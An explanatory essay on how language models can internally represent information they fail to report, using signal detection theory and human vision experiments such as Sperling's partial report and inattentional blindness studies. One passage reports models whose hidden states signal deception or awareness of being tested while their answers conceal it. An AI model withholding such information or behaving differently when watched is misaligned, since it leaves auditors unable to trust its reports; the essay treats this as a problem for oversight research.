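# Eliciting What Language Models Represent but Fail to Report

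## How a model can hold information and not report it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a lot of text to predict the next word, and is then trained further (post-training) to answer questions and follow instructions. To produce each answer, it computes a huge number of intermediate values that users never see. These values can carry information that the answer omits or contradicts, which is called the model's latent knowledge. The model's report is what it says or chooses when asked, and an ordinary test measures only the report. Psychologists have found the same gap in people, who can sometimes pick out the colour of a shape they have just denied noticing.

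A vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) may well answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that has been recoloured blue in a photograph. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models 493 pictures of this kind, then trained simple classifiers to identify the colour in the picture from the models' internal states alone. The classifiers did about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The models' internal states therefore contained the correct colour even when the answer was wrong, and the error arose between those states and the answer.

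### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. If the prompt includes an image, a separate vision encoder cuts it into patches and turns these into tokens too. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every position in the prompt. In the first layers, the hidden state encodes little more than which token is at that position. Later layers add more information, so the hidden state at the word "bank" might encode whether the text is about money or a river.

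Part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and it runs in one direction only: a position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. This matters a lot for what follows. In most vision-language models the image comes before the question, so the hidden states at the image positions cannot depend on the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Unused*. Whatever those states encode about the banana, the model computed it before any word about colour had arrived. (The same goes for a text with a question after it.)

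Later tokens never alter the results for earlier ones, so the model can store those results in a key-value cache and reuse them. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) showed a small open model four coloured squares and asked which of six colours had been in a given place. The model chose correctly on 84.4% of trials when the picture was in the prompt with the question, and on 85.0% when only the cache remained. Near-equal scores are expected from the architecture, because the question's token positions draw on stored results in both conditions and have no access to the pixels in either.

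The model chooses each token of its answer using only the final-layer hidden state at the last position. It multiplies this state by a fixed matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Information about the banana therefore has to get from the image positions to the last position, either directly or through the question positions, and then raise the score of the right word. The readout is the series of steps that turns information in hidden states into an answer.

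### Five reasons for a missing or wrong report

The answer "yellow" is compatible with at least five different things having happened inside the model.

Maybe the model never encoded the colour. If the vision encoder lost it, later layers have nothing to recover, and rewording the question will not help. This does happen, though perhaps less often than one would guess. Veikherman and colleagues, whose own example is a model that calls a red traffic light green, studied errors about colour, material and shape in two models with 7 billion parameters each. They estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. (The bounds rest on an assumption about how their detector responds when they add noise to the object.)

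A model can also encode information that fails to reach the last position, where the answer forms. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) gave models two pictures, marked a point in one, and asked which of four points in the other matched it. When the points matched in meaning, such as the same body part on two different animals, a classifier could find the match in the hidden states at the image positions. The match was much harder to find at the last position, and the models answered poorly.

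A third possibility is that the information pushes the answer in the right direction, but not far enough to change it. Every yes-or-no answer involves a criterion, the amount of evidence required before saying yes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme case. A very small model was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half did. The model scored YES above NO every time, so it always answered YES. But in a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the gap between the two scores was larger for the valid one about 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off for this gap from zero to a single fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

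Moving a cut-off does not help when the readout turns the information into the wrong answer. In the same two-picture task, Zhang also used exact copies of meaningless squiggles. With these, the result of the comparison did reach the last position, where a classifier picked the right option 64% of the time, compared with 41% for the model itself. Recalibrating the model's answer scores did not remove the gap. The answer format can also cause this kind of failure. When Frontera Del Valle kept the coloured squares and the six options but wrote the options as angles on a colour wheel, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 21.8%, where guessing would give 16.7%. A tester who used only the angles would have concluded that the model could not tell the colours apart.

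Finally, the model may withhold the information. It could report it, but its training or instructions lead it to say something else or nothing. The most relevant evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method for listing the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In separate safety tests, the list included words such as "fake" and "fictional", even though the model had not mentioned that it might be in a test. It's not obvious that all of this counts as withholding, since a model may only have omitted something nobody asked about. To call the information withheld, one would want to see the model still not report it when asked directly.

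All five cases produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, but they need very different fixes. If a model's cut-off is in the wrong place, the fix is to move it, and a better vision encoder will not help. Moving the cut-off will not help a model that never registered the colour.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have a standard tool for pulling one of the five reasons, the criterion, apart from the rest. Signal detection theory treats an observer as receiving some amount of evidence on each trial. Evidence varies from trial to trial even when nothing is there (noise), and tends to be higher when something is (signal plus noise). The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. Two rates summarise the results: the hit rate H, the share of signal trials with a yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of noise trials with a yes. Nartker,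 Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas, which assume that both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions of equal spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation, and it does not depend on where the observer puts the criterion. The value c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between those means, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes.

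Suppose two observers each face equal numbers of signal and noise trials.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious observer | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.50 | −2.05 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 64.5% |
| Neutral observer | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 1.54 | 0.00 | 78% |

Both observers have a d′ of about 1.56 (the small difference comes from rounding the rates), so they distinguish signal from noise equally well, even though the cautious one misses more than two thirds of the signals. They differ only in how much evidence they require before reporting a signal.

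Accuracy can also mislead by making models that behave differently look alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on a benchmark about when to call an external tool, such as a search function. Their accuracies, averaged over examples that called for the tool and examples that didn't, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

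Some care is needed in carrying the theory over to models. The YES-only model shows one problem. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, where z is infinite. The usual repair adds half a count to each cell of the results table, and here that repair gives a d′ of exactly 0, which suggests a model with no sensitivity at all. From the gaps between the YES and NO scores, Villuri and colleagues calculate a d′ of 1.72. So where a tester can get at the scores, it's better to compute sensitivity from them than from the answers. (With people this option doesn't exist, and the nearest thing is a confidence rating.)

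A positive c also does not necessarily mean caution about the evidence. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a given tool in a given situation was wise, then reversed the question, for instance by asking whether it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the bias was mostly toward the word "No", regardless of what it meant. The other twelve tended not to endorse the action under either wording.

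There is also no obvious setting that changes only a model's criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. It found that changing the temperature changes both sensitivity and criterion, because the model may then generate a different answer, which changes what is being judged.

The theory is very good at ruling out a criterion as the full explanation. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether German chat messages were written by students or by AI. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, however the question was worded. Some of the models may be strongly reluctant to say "AI", but reluctance can't fully explain the smallest model's results. Its confidence ratings gave a random AI message a higher AI rating than a random human message only 20 to 34%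 of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A criterion moves the cut-off for all messages alike, so it cannot reverse their order.

Low sensitivity in the answers could mean that the model never encoded the information, that the information was lost before the last position, or that the readout distorted it. Withholding is even harder to identify from answers, since a model trained to deny something can look just like an observer with a very high criterion. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the hidden states.

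### Probes, and why overseers want them

The basic tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. Each hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To build a probe for "blue", a researcher collects hidden states from many prompts with blue objects and many without, and fits a flat boundary that puts as many points as possible on the correct side. The researcher then tests whether the boundary also sorts points that weren't used to fit it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained probes on a model that played a board game, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Flat boundaries failed at first, but they worked in a later attempt that encoded the board differently.

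A successful probe shows only that the information is decodable. The probe could be computing part of the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about probes that find the right result of a sum the model got wrong, since they might have learned to do the arithmetic from the numbers in the question. The model also may not use what the probe finds. Information counts as used only if altering it changes the model's behaviour. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) found answers decodable from the middle layers of three models, but replacing the hidden states at single positions almost never changed the output.

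This matters to developers and outside auditors because most of their tests consist of asking the model something and grading its answer. If a model reviews a piece of code and its hidden states register a bug that the review leaves out, the overseer would want to know about it. The omission matters more when the model represents that it is being tested and does not say so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that suppressing these internal signs of a test could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. An auditor who relied only on the model's answers would have passed it. Researchers call the problem of reliably getting such information out of a model eliciting latent knowledge. It is difficult because nobody can check the result against what the model says.

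## Cues given after the stimulus in human vision experiments

Psychologists had a similar problem in studying human vision. People who saw a card of letters for a fraction of a second would name four or five of them and insist that they had seen more. Asking them to list every letter couldn't show whether they had, because they might have forgotten some before they could name them. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, avoided this problem by asking for only part of the card and telling people which part after the card had gone.

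### Sperling's partial report experiment

Five trained observers looked into a tachistoscope, a device that lights up a card for a precise length of time. The cards showed consonants, sometimes mixed with digits. The light usually lasted 50 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move much, and the view was dark before and after. The observers then filled in a grid, guessing when unsure, and Sperling counted a symbol as correct only if it was in the right place.

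When the observers had to write down the whole card, they got about 4.3 symbols right on average, with individual averages from about 3.8 to 5.2. Once a card had more symbols than that, adding or rearranging letters made almost no difference to how many they got right. Sperling also varied the exposure time from 15 to 500 milliseconds, with almost no effect.

In the partial report condition, a tone sounded as the light went off. A high tone meant the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. The tones came in random order, and the observer wrote down only the requested row. On the largest cards, which had three rows of four symbols, observers got 76% of the requested row right, or about three symbols.

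Three symbols may look worse than 4.3. But the observers didn't know which row they would need until the card had gone, so they must have had about three symbols available in every row. The requested row is a random sample of the card, and the share reported from it estimates the share available overall:

symbols available ≈ share of the requested row reported × symbols on the card = 0.76 × 12 ≈ 9.1

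Sperling compares this to a school exam, where a few questions can show roughly how much of a course a student knows, provided the student hasn't seen them in advance. The estimate of 9.1 symbols is more than twice what the same observers reported when they wrote down all they could from the same kind of card. Lucky guesses can't explain the gap, since Sperling calculates that they add at most about 0.4 of a symbol. He also treats 9.1 as a lower bound, because a better procedure might have given a higher estimate.

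The advantage faded quickly when the tone came later. With a delay of one second, observers got only 38% of the requested row right on the 12-symbol cards. This gives an estimated 4.6 symbols available, barely more than in whole report. On the nine-letter cards, however, accuracy was still 69% after a second, which gives an estimate of 6.2 letters. Sperling suggests that reporting some letters may interfere with reporting others, in which case a row of three would suffer less than a row of four. If so, the estimate at long delays reflects both the length of the report and what is left in memory.

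Sperling concluded that the observers were reading from a fading visual image. They said the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the light went off. Scores also fell by roughly half when the card was followed by a bright white field instead of a dark one, and it's hard to see why a blank field would damage a memory of letter names. Neisser named this short-lived visual store iconic memory in 1967, according to Hanover College's online version of the experiment.

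### What the sampling inference needs

The inference fails if observers can foresee the cue. Suppose someone can hold only four symbols from a card of twelve, but knows that the tone will indicate the top row. They read the top row and score 100%, so the formula gives an estimate of twelve. If they don't know which row will be cued, they can still choose to read the top row, but it will be cued only a third of the time, and the formula then gives the correct answer of four.

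If the cue comes before the card, accuracy on the cued row can't be used to estimate how much of the whole card was available to observers. When Sperling sounded the tone 50 milliseconds before the light, accuracy on the 12-symbol cards was 82%. That would mean 9.8 symbols were available, but the observers could have ignored two of the three rows.

People can still bet on which row will be cued when the tones are random. One observer told Sperling that he gave both rows of an eight-letter card equal attention when the tone came early, but bet on one row when it came late. His errors are consistent with this account. They split 19 to 21 between his favoured row and the other at short delays, and 4 to 26 at long delays. Sperling responded by using larger cards and three tones, which made betting less rewarding, and by telling observers not to read the card until they heard the tone.

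The cue must also carry no information about the answer. The high tone told observers where to look and nothing about which letters were there. Suppose that it had also narrowed each letter down to two possibilities. Someone who had seen nothing at all would then get half the row right by guessing, and the formula would credit them with six symbols out of twelve. (Both conditions apply equally to late cues given to language models.)

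Finally, the requested part has to be small enough to report in full. Observers shown two rows of four letters got 90% of the requested row right when they had to write only that row, but 69% of it right when they had to write the other row afterwards.

A cue can meet all these conditions and still fail to elicit additional information. In another of Sperling's experiments, observers reported only the digits on a card after a short tone and only the letters after a long one. The resulting estimate was just 0.2 of a symbol higher than in whole report. Telling observers in advance which kind to report didn't help either, so the failure can't be explained by the image fading before the cue. Perhaps an observer can go straight to the top row, but has to identify each symbol before knowing whether it is a digit. Anyone who had tried only this cue would have wrongly concluded that observers had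 nothing more to report.

### Cues a second or more after the picture

People often miss a change between two pictures when a blank screen separates them, an effect known as change blindness. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, used this effect to look for memories that outlast Sperling's image. Their observers saw eight rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again, and had to say whether a particular rectangle had changed orientation. In one condition, a line pointed to that rectangle during the grey interval. Psychologists call this a retro-cue because it directs attention to something that is no longer visible.

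Since the answer is now yes or no, guessing matters much more. Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, correct for it with a formula that simplifies to

K = N × (H − F)

where N is the number of rectangles, H the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and K the estimated number of rectangles in memory. The reasoning is again about sampling. If an observer remembers K of the N rectangles, a random cue picks one of those with probability K/N, and the observer answers correctly. Otherwise they guess "changed" at some rate g. So H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and F = (1 − K/N)g, and subtracting one from the other leaves K/N. With eight rectangles, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, K is 6.4.

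Sligte and colleagues used up to 32 rectangles. The philosopher Ned Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, gives the capacities from both experiments:

| When the cue came | Landman and colleagues, 8 rectangles | Sligte and colleagues, 32 white rectangles on black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the first array | almost 8 | no such condition |
| 10 milliseconds after it | no such condition | close to 32 |
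| During the blank, a second or so later | 6 to 7 | about 16 |
| With the second array | 4 | just over 4 |

The last two rows matter most. Sligte and colleagues gave both cues one second after the first array disappeared. The only difference was that the second array had already been on screen for 100 milliseconds before one of them. The fall from about 16 to just over 4 therefore can't be due to elapsed time. They propose that the second array overwrites most of what people remember of the first, unless a cue has already singled out an item and protected it.

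Sligte and colleagues also checked whether an after-image in the eye could explain the advantage. White rectangles on black leave a strong after-image, and red ones on an equally bright grey leave a weak one. With a cue after 10 milliseconds, observers did much better with the white rectangles, but a flash of light before the cue removed the difference. With a cue after a second, neither the colours nor the flash had an effect, but a display of irrelevant rectangles in the same places lowered scores to those obtained with the latest cue. Much of the early advantage therefore seems to come from the retina, and the later one from a more durable memory further up the visual system, which they call fragile visual short-term memory. With eight rectangles, observers still had about 7 available after one second, 6 after two and a half and 5 after four.

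To discourage people from remembering several rectangles as a single shape, Sligte and colleagues rotated all the other rectangles between the two arrays, so that anyone relying on the overall shape would see a change every time. They later found that the rotation had inflated the advantage of the retro-cue by about 20%. They also tried letters, digits and zodiac signs, which are hard to combine, and the retro-cue still roughly doubled capacity. The large numbers come from practised people, however. The observers in the 32-rectangle experiment had first trained for three hours, which raised their scores.

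Landman and colleagues sometimes cued a wrong rectangle before the right one. Observers did no worse than with a single cue, so attending to one remembered item evidently doesn't erase the others.

The formula for K assumes that people either remember a rectangle or have no information about it. Signal detection theory would treat the memory as graded. A fall from 16 to 4 items could then mean that many memories became noisier, and the number of items would be only a convenient summary.

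### Whether people experience more than they can report

The main parties to the debate about these experiments agree that a good deal of information remains in the brain after the picture disappears, which is all the sampling inference requires. They disagree about whether people consciously experience that information. Phillips (2016), in *No watershed for overflow*, distinguishes "overflow" theorists, who think experience is richer than what thought can take up, from "no overflow" theorists, who deny this.

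Block is the best-known overflow theorist. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) separates phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. His case for overflow starts with Sperling's observers, who say they see all or almost all of the letters. The late cue shows that enough detail was there to identify most of them. Block argues that the simplest explanation is that the observers are right, and that experience has room for more than the four or so items that working memory can hold for report. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he compares the letters to lottery tickets, because any one of them could have been reported even though most of them had to be left out.

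Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), explain the same scores without overflow. On their account, the brain stores the letters unconsciously until the cue draws attention to a row. Before the cue, observers are conscious of a few letters and of the presence of others they can't identify. Their best evidence is that people can be badly wrong about how much they see. In one demonstration, a computer replaces every word on a page with Xs except the one the reader is looking at, and readers don't notice. This shows that a feeling of seeing everything can be mistaken, but it's weaker evidence about Sperling's observers, who could report most of whichever row the tone picked.

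Cohen and Dennett also argue that nobody could test a claim about experience that is entirely inaccessible. They imagine surgeons who disconnect the colour areas of a patient's brain from the rest of it, while leaving activity within those areas intact. When shown a red apple, the patient says it has no colour. A theory that locates colour experience in those areas implies that the patient still experiences red, but nothing the patient says or does could confirm this.

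Block replies that this confuses two claims, because the patient can't access the colour at all, whereas Sperling's observers can access any row they hear a tone for. That seems right, but both sides still predict the same scores, so we can't use the scores to tell whether the uncued rows were conscious. Block thinks scientists can still choose the theory that best fits all the evidence, including evidence from the brain, much as they can estimate an instrument's errors without a perfect instrument to compare it with.

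As one piece of evidence, Block cites an experiment on unconscious memory by Soto and colleagues. People who said they had seen nothing still judged the tilt of a hidden pattern correctly slightly more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Block considers this effect far too weak to account for remembering five rectangles for four seconds. But the experimenters had deliberately made the pattern hard to see, while the rectangles were in plain view, so an unconscious trace of the rectangles could well be much stronger.

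Phillips argues that the late cue may shape the experience itself. Perhaps an experience isn't complete at the moment the light goes off. If the tone arrives while the brain is still working out what was there, it could make the top row clear, and a different tone would have made the bottom row clear instead. Each report would then be true to the experience behind it. But nobody would have experienced all three rows clearly at once, and adding them up would combine experiences that never occurred together. (The rows would still all have left information behind, or the tone would have nothing to work on.)

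Sperling's timings are compatible with this explanation. His tones just before and just after the light were only a tenth of a second apart, accuracy was similar for both, and he thought observers probably responded to both in the same way. The retro-cue results are harder to explain this way, because the experience would have to stay unfinished for seconds. To explain those results, Phillips appeals to "non-conscious informational persistence", in a passage Block quotes, which brings his view close to Cohen and Dennett's.

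Other critics hold that people see only a summary or some fragments of the array and mistake this for the whole. One study gives the summary version some support, because people tracking four moving discs also knew roughly where the centre of a group of four others was. Block finds it hard to imagine experiencing a letter with no particular shape, or a rectangle that is neither upright nor flat, but critics need not share that difficulty.

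The fragment version has been tested more directly. Kouider and colleagues ran a version of Sperling's experiment in which some letters were rotated or flipped. When asked afterwards what had been on the screen, people sometimes picked the normal letter in place of an altered one, but only for rows that the tone had not cued. Apparently they had seen pieces of a letter and filled in the rest. Block replies that the experimenters had lowered the contrast and followed the letters with a masking pattern, so hardly any of the fading image was left to study. People got only 1.47 of the four letters in a cued row, which is 4.4 out of 12 by Sperling's formula. He also puts the errors due to filling in at only 10 to 15%, and accepts that the image may consist of fragments, as long as they are detailed enough to tell letters apart.

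*Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* goes further than most critics. It rejects both camps' picture of a series of memory stores, each with a smaller capacity than the last, and argues that without this picture the late-cue experiments do not support Block.

The dispute remains open. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that every conscious experience must have both phenomenal content and access. A letter that met only one of these conditions would then count as unconscious, however well the brain had stored it. But access, as they define it, requires only a minimal influence on thought or behaviour, and a letter that nobody asked about might have that influence if it helped give the observer the impression of a full card.

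## Unnoticed stimuli and reluctant reports in human experiments

Sperling's observers said they had seen more than they could name. In experiments on inattentional blindness, something appears in plain view while people are busy with another task, and they say they noticed nothing. Someone who saw a little but wasn't sure enough to say so could also answer "no", though many researchers have taken these denials at face value.

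### Missing what is in plain view

Mack and Rock, in *Inattentional Blindness* (1998), flashed a cross on a screen and asked people which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, an unexpected shape appeared with the cross, and Mack and Rock then asked whether people had seen anything else. In the next trial people knew that something might appear, and in the last they ignored the cross and only looked for anything else. Mack and Rock measured inattentional blindness by how much more often people noticed the shape in the last trial than in the fourth, so the measure leaves out people who would have missed it even when looking.

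About 25% of people were blind to the shape in this sense when they looked directly at the cross and the shape was a little to one side. When the positions were swapped, about 75% were blind to it, even though they were now looking directly at the shape. Mack and Rock concluded that there is no conscious perception without attention. Yet people usually noticed their own name, and usually missed it if one letter was different. Their visual systems must have distinguished the name from a near copy before they attended to it, so the visual system evidently does quite a lot of processing without attention.

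Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, found the same effect with events that lasted several seconds. Observers watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the game for five seconds. The 192 observers were split evenly across 16 combinations of intruder, team, counting task and film style, and 46% of them missed the intruder. Keeping separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes raised the figure from 36% to 55%. In some videos the players and the intruder were see-through, which made them harder to follow, but a third of observers missed the intruder even in ordinary footage.

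The gorilla was black, and 58% of those counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. Most and colleagues (2001) studied this effect with simple shapes moving on a screen. People noticed an unexpected object more often the more it resembled the shapes they were tracking and the less it resembled those they were ignoring. Psychologists call the features that someone is looking for their attentional set. People can miss even a conspicuous object that doesn't match their attentional set. Nearly 30% of people tracking black or white shapes missed a bright red cross that was on screen for five seconds.

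Professional training doesn't prevent inattentional blindness. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Other radiology experiments described in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) used objects that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. Expertise can even make people miss more. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), Robson and Tangen hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large. The researchers think the analysts were better at filtering out details irrelevant to the match.

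All these figures depend on what people said afterwards. Simons and Chabris asked four questions, starting with whether observers had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who didn't mention the event in answer to the first question reported it on a later one. But Nartker and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to take back an answer they have just given, so others may have noticed the event without reporting it.

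People might also have seen the event and forgotten it, an explanation known as inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris doubt this because of earlier experiments with the umbrella woman. When the film stopped with her halfway across the court, only 7% of viewers reported her, against 35% of those who watched to the end. In another version the film stopped when she was two thirds of the way across, and viewers immediately had to choose between a picture of her and one of a boy with a soda can. After a correction for guessing, 30% had noticed her, about as many as in ordinary interviews.

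*Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* describes another test for forgetting. Each observer did 300 trials, half of which contained an extra item, such as an arrow, that could act as a cue. If people had seen these cues and then forgotten them, the cues should have affected them in the usual way. The study concludes that the blindness is mostly a failure of perception, not memory.

### Asking people to guess about what they missed

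The umbrella experiment with two pictures found no sign that forced choice reveals more than an interview, but a small experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Nartker and colleagues recruited more than 25,000 people online. Their first experiment used the cross task, and on the fourth trial a thin red line appeared near the left or right edge of the display for 200 milliseconds. They first asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual on that trial that hadn't been there before. They then told everyone there had been a red line and asked them to say or guess which side it was on.

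Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. If they had had no information about the line, about half of them should have picked the correct side. In fact 68 did, or 63.6%. Four more experiments varied the design:

| Experiment | Unexpected object | People analysed | Said no when the object was there | Correct guesses among those who said no | Criterion (c) for the yes/no question |
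| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 374 | 28.6% | Side 64% | not measured |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 1,261 | 27.7% | Colour 59% | 0.31 |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 5,296 | 30.9% | Side 56% | not measured |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 1,278 | 57.3% | Colour 65%, shape 54%, side 52% | 0.85 |
| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 10,830 | 29.0% | Colour 52%, shape 54%, side 51% | 0.45 |

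Guessing would give 50% accuracy throughout. (The accuracies for experiments 3 and 5 are derived from other figures that Nartker and colleagues and their reviewers give.) All the results are significantly above chance except those for side in the last two experiments, where the object was moving. But the effects are small, particularly in the largest experiment.

In experiments 2, 4 and 5, a quarter to a third of participants were shown no unexpected object but answered the same questions. These sham trials give the false-alarm rate, which researchers had rarely measured in studies of inattentional blindness. In experiment 5, 7.2% of people shown no object said they had noticed something, compared with 71.0% of those shown one. By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity (d′) is 2.01 and the criterion (c) is 0.45, so people leaned towards answering "no".

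The sham trials also show what people guess when there is nothing to see. In experiment 2, 78% of people who were shown no line guessed "blue". If the experiment had used only blue lines and no sham trials, this preference for answering "blue" would have looked like accurate colour perception.

A subtler problem with experiment 4 is that people who saw nothing could still guess the object's colour better than chance. Participants counted how often either the white or the black squares bounced off the edges of the display. They missed 87% of unexpected objects in the other colour and only 29% of those in the colour they were tracking, so about three quarters of the people who said they had noticed nothing had missed an object in the other colour. Someone who saw nothing could reason that they would probably have noticed an object in the tracked colour, guess the other one and be right about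 three quarters of the time. People did guess the other colour about 80% of the time, which would by itself produce the 65% in the table. Nartker and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the result. In experiment 5, where everyone tracked white squares and the unexpected object was orange or green, d′ for colour fell from 0.82 to 0.12.

All these figures describe groups. Each person can do only one critical trial, because afterwards they expect something to appear. Nartker and colleagues therefore treat everyone's answers as if they came from one "super subject". This can show that the group had some information about the line, but not which people had it.

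### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

In the reviews eLife published with the study by Nartker and colleagues, the editors called the evidence in an earlier version incomplete, but later judged it convincing. The first reviewer agreed that a yes/no question alone overestimates inattentional blindness, but doubted that signal detection theory suits such a question. The second praised the amount of data and the use of signal detection measures. Both thought that Nartker and colleagues had read too much into their results.

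The first reviewer calculated the size of the overestimate. In experiment 1, 39 of the people who said no picked the wrong side. If they were guessing, about 39 others must have picked the right side by luck, which leaves 29 who had real information. Counting those 29 as noticers lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same calculation gives smaller corrections in experiments 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that most of the blindness is genuine.

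Nartker and colleagues reject the calculation because it assumes that each person either saw the line or did not. The formula for K makes the same assumption about remembered rectangles. If perception comes in degrees, all 107 people may have had weak evidence of the line. The confidence ratings in experiment 3 fit this graded view slightly better. People who said no with little confidence picked the correct side 60% of the time, compared with 51% for people who were fairly or very sure. However, a mixture of people who saw the line and people who didn't could produce the same pattern if those who saw it were less sure of their "no".

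The most disputed result comes from the 204 people in experiment 3 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. They still showed some sensitivity to which side the line was on, with a d′ of 0.34 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.60). The 601 people who were one step less confident had a d′ of only 0.05, although one would expect less certain people to do better. The first reviewer noticed that 18 of the 204 were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and suspected that these 18 had misread the confidence scale.

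Nartker and colleagues reply that people who said yes should have misread the scale just as often, yet of the 2,677 who were highly confident that they had noticed something, only 28 gave the lowest confidence rating for the side. They add that someone can be sure that nothing was there and also sure that, if anything was, it was on the left. The first argument is fairly good evidence against a misread scale, but it doesn't rule out a slip on the yes/no question. Among roughly 2,700 people who were highly confident that they had noticed something, fewer than 1% would need to click no by mistake to produce 18 such cases. The result needs repeating with a clearer question, such as the single scale the reviewer suggests, which runs from highly confident of having noticed nothing to highly confident of having noticed something.

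The reviewer also wanted a final trial with full attention, like Mack and Rock's, to check that people could see the object when they looked for it. Nartker and colleagues answer that nobody looking for a bright orange shape would miss it in five seconds. That's convincing for experiment 5, but less so for a thin line shown near the edge of the screen for a fifth of a second. The missing control matters mainly for whether inattention caused the denials, and has little bearing on whether the people who denied noticing had information they didn't report.

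The measured criterion, c, is also open to question. With a hit rate of 71%, c would be zero only if 29% of people who were shown nothing extra said they had noticed something unusual. The reviewer finds it hard to imagine so many people doing this. Nartker and colleagues respond that signal detection theory applies to any choice between two kinds of event, and that false alarms were already more common than one might have guessed. The theory does apply, but people who say yes only when they are sure will have a positive c whether or not they left out anything they experienced. A positive c alone therefore can't show that they underreported their experience.

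The second reviewer, writing before the final revision, objected that the field does not rely on a single yes/no question, and listed 18 papers with follow-ups. In one of the reviewer's own experiments, a virtual reality headset removed the colour from everything outside the centre of people's gaze. The experimenters asked four increasingly pointed questions and then replayed the scene. Nartker and colleagues reply that most such follow-ups are more yes/no questions, with the same bias. Other follow-ups are hard. For example, one study asked people to pick the object from 12 alternatives, which someone with only a rough impression would probably fail to do.

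This reviewer also asked whether correct guesses might be subliminal priming, in which a stimulus influences people without their being conscious of it. Nartker and colleagues favour the explanation that people saw the objects faintly but consciously, though they call that claim tentative and secondary. They removed the sentence "the inattentionally blind can see after all" when revising the paper. The Transmitter's headline, *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, is therefore stronger than the study's main claim, which is only that people who denied noticing objects had, as a group, information about them. Simons, who did not take part in the study, told the magazine that the study shows awareness isn't all-or-nothing.

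### Blindsight

A more dramatic version of the same puzzle occurs in people with damage to the primary visual cortex, who often say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. In 1974 Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient who denied seeing anything there but, when pressed to guess, could point to lights and tell simple patterns apart well above chance. This ability is now called blindsight. A patient can do hundreds of trials, unlike people in an inattentional blindness experiment, so researchers can measure one person's accuracy directly.

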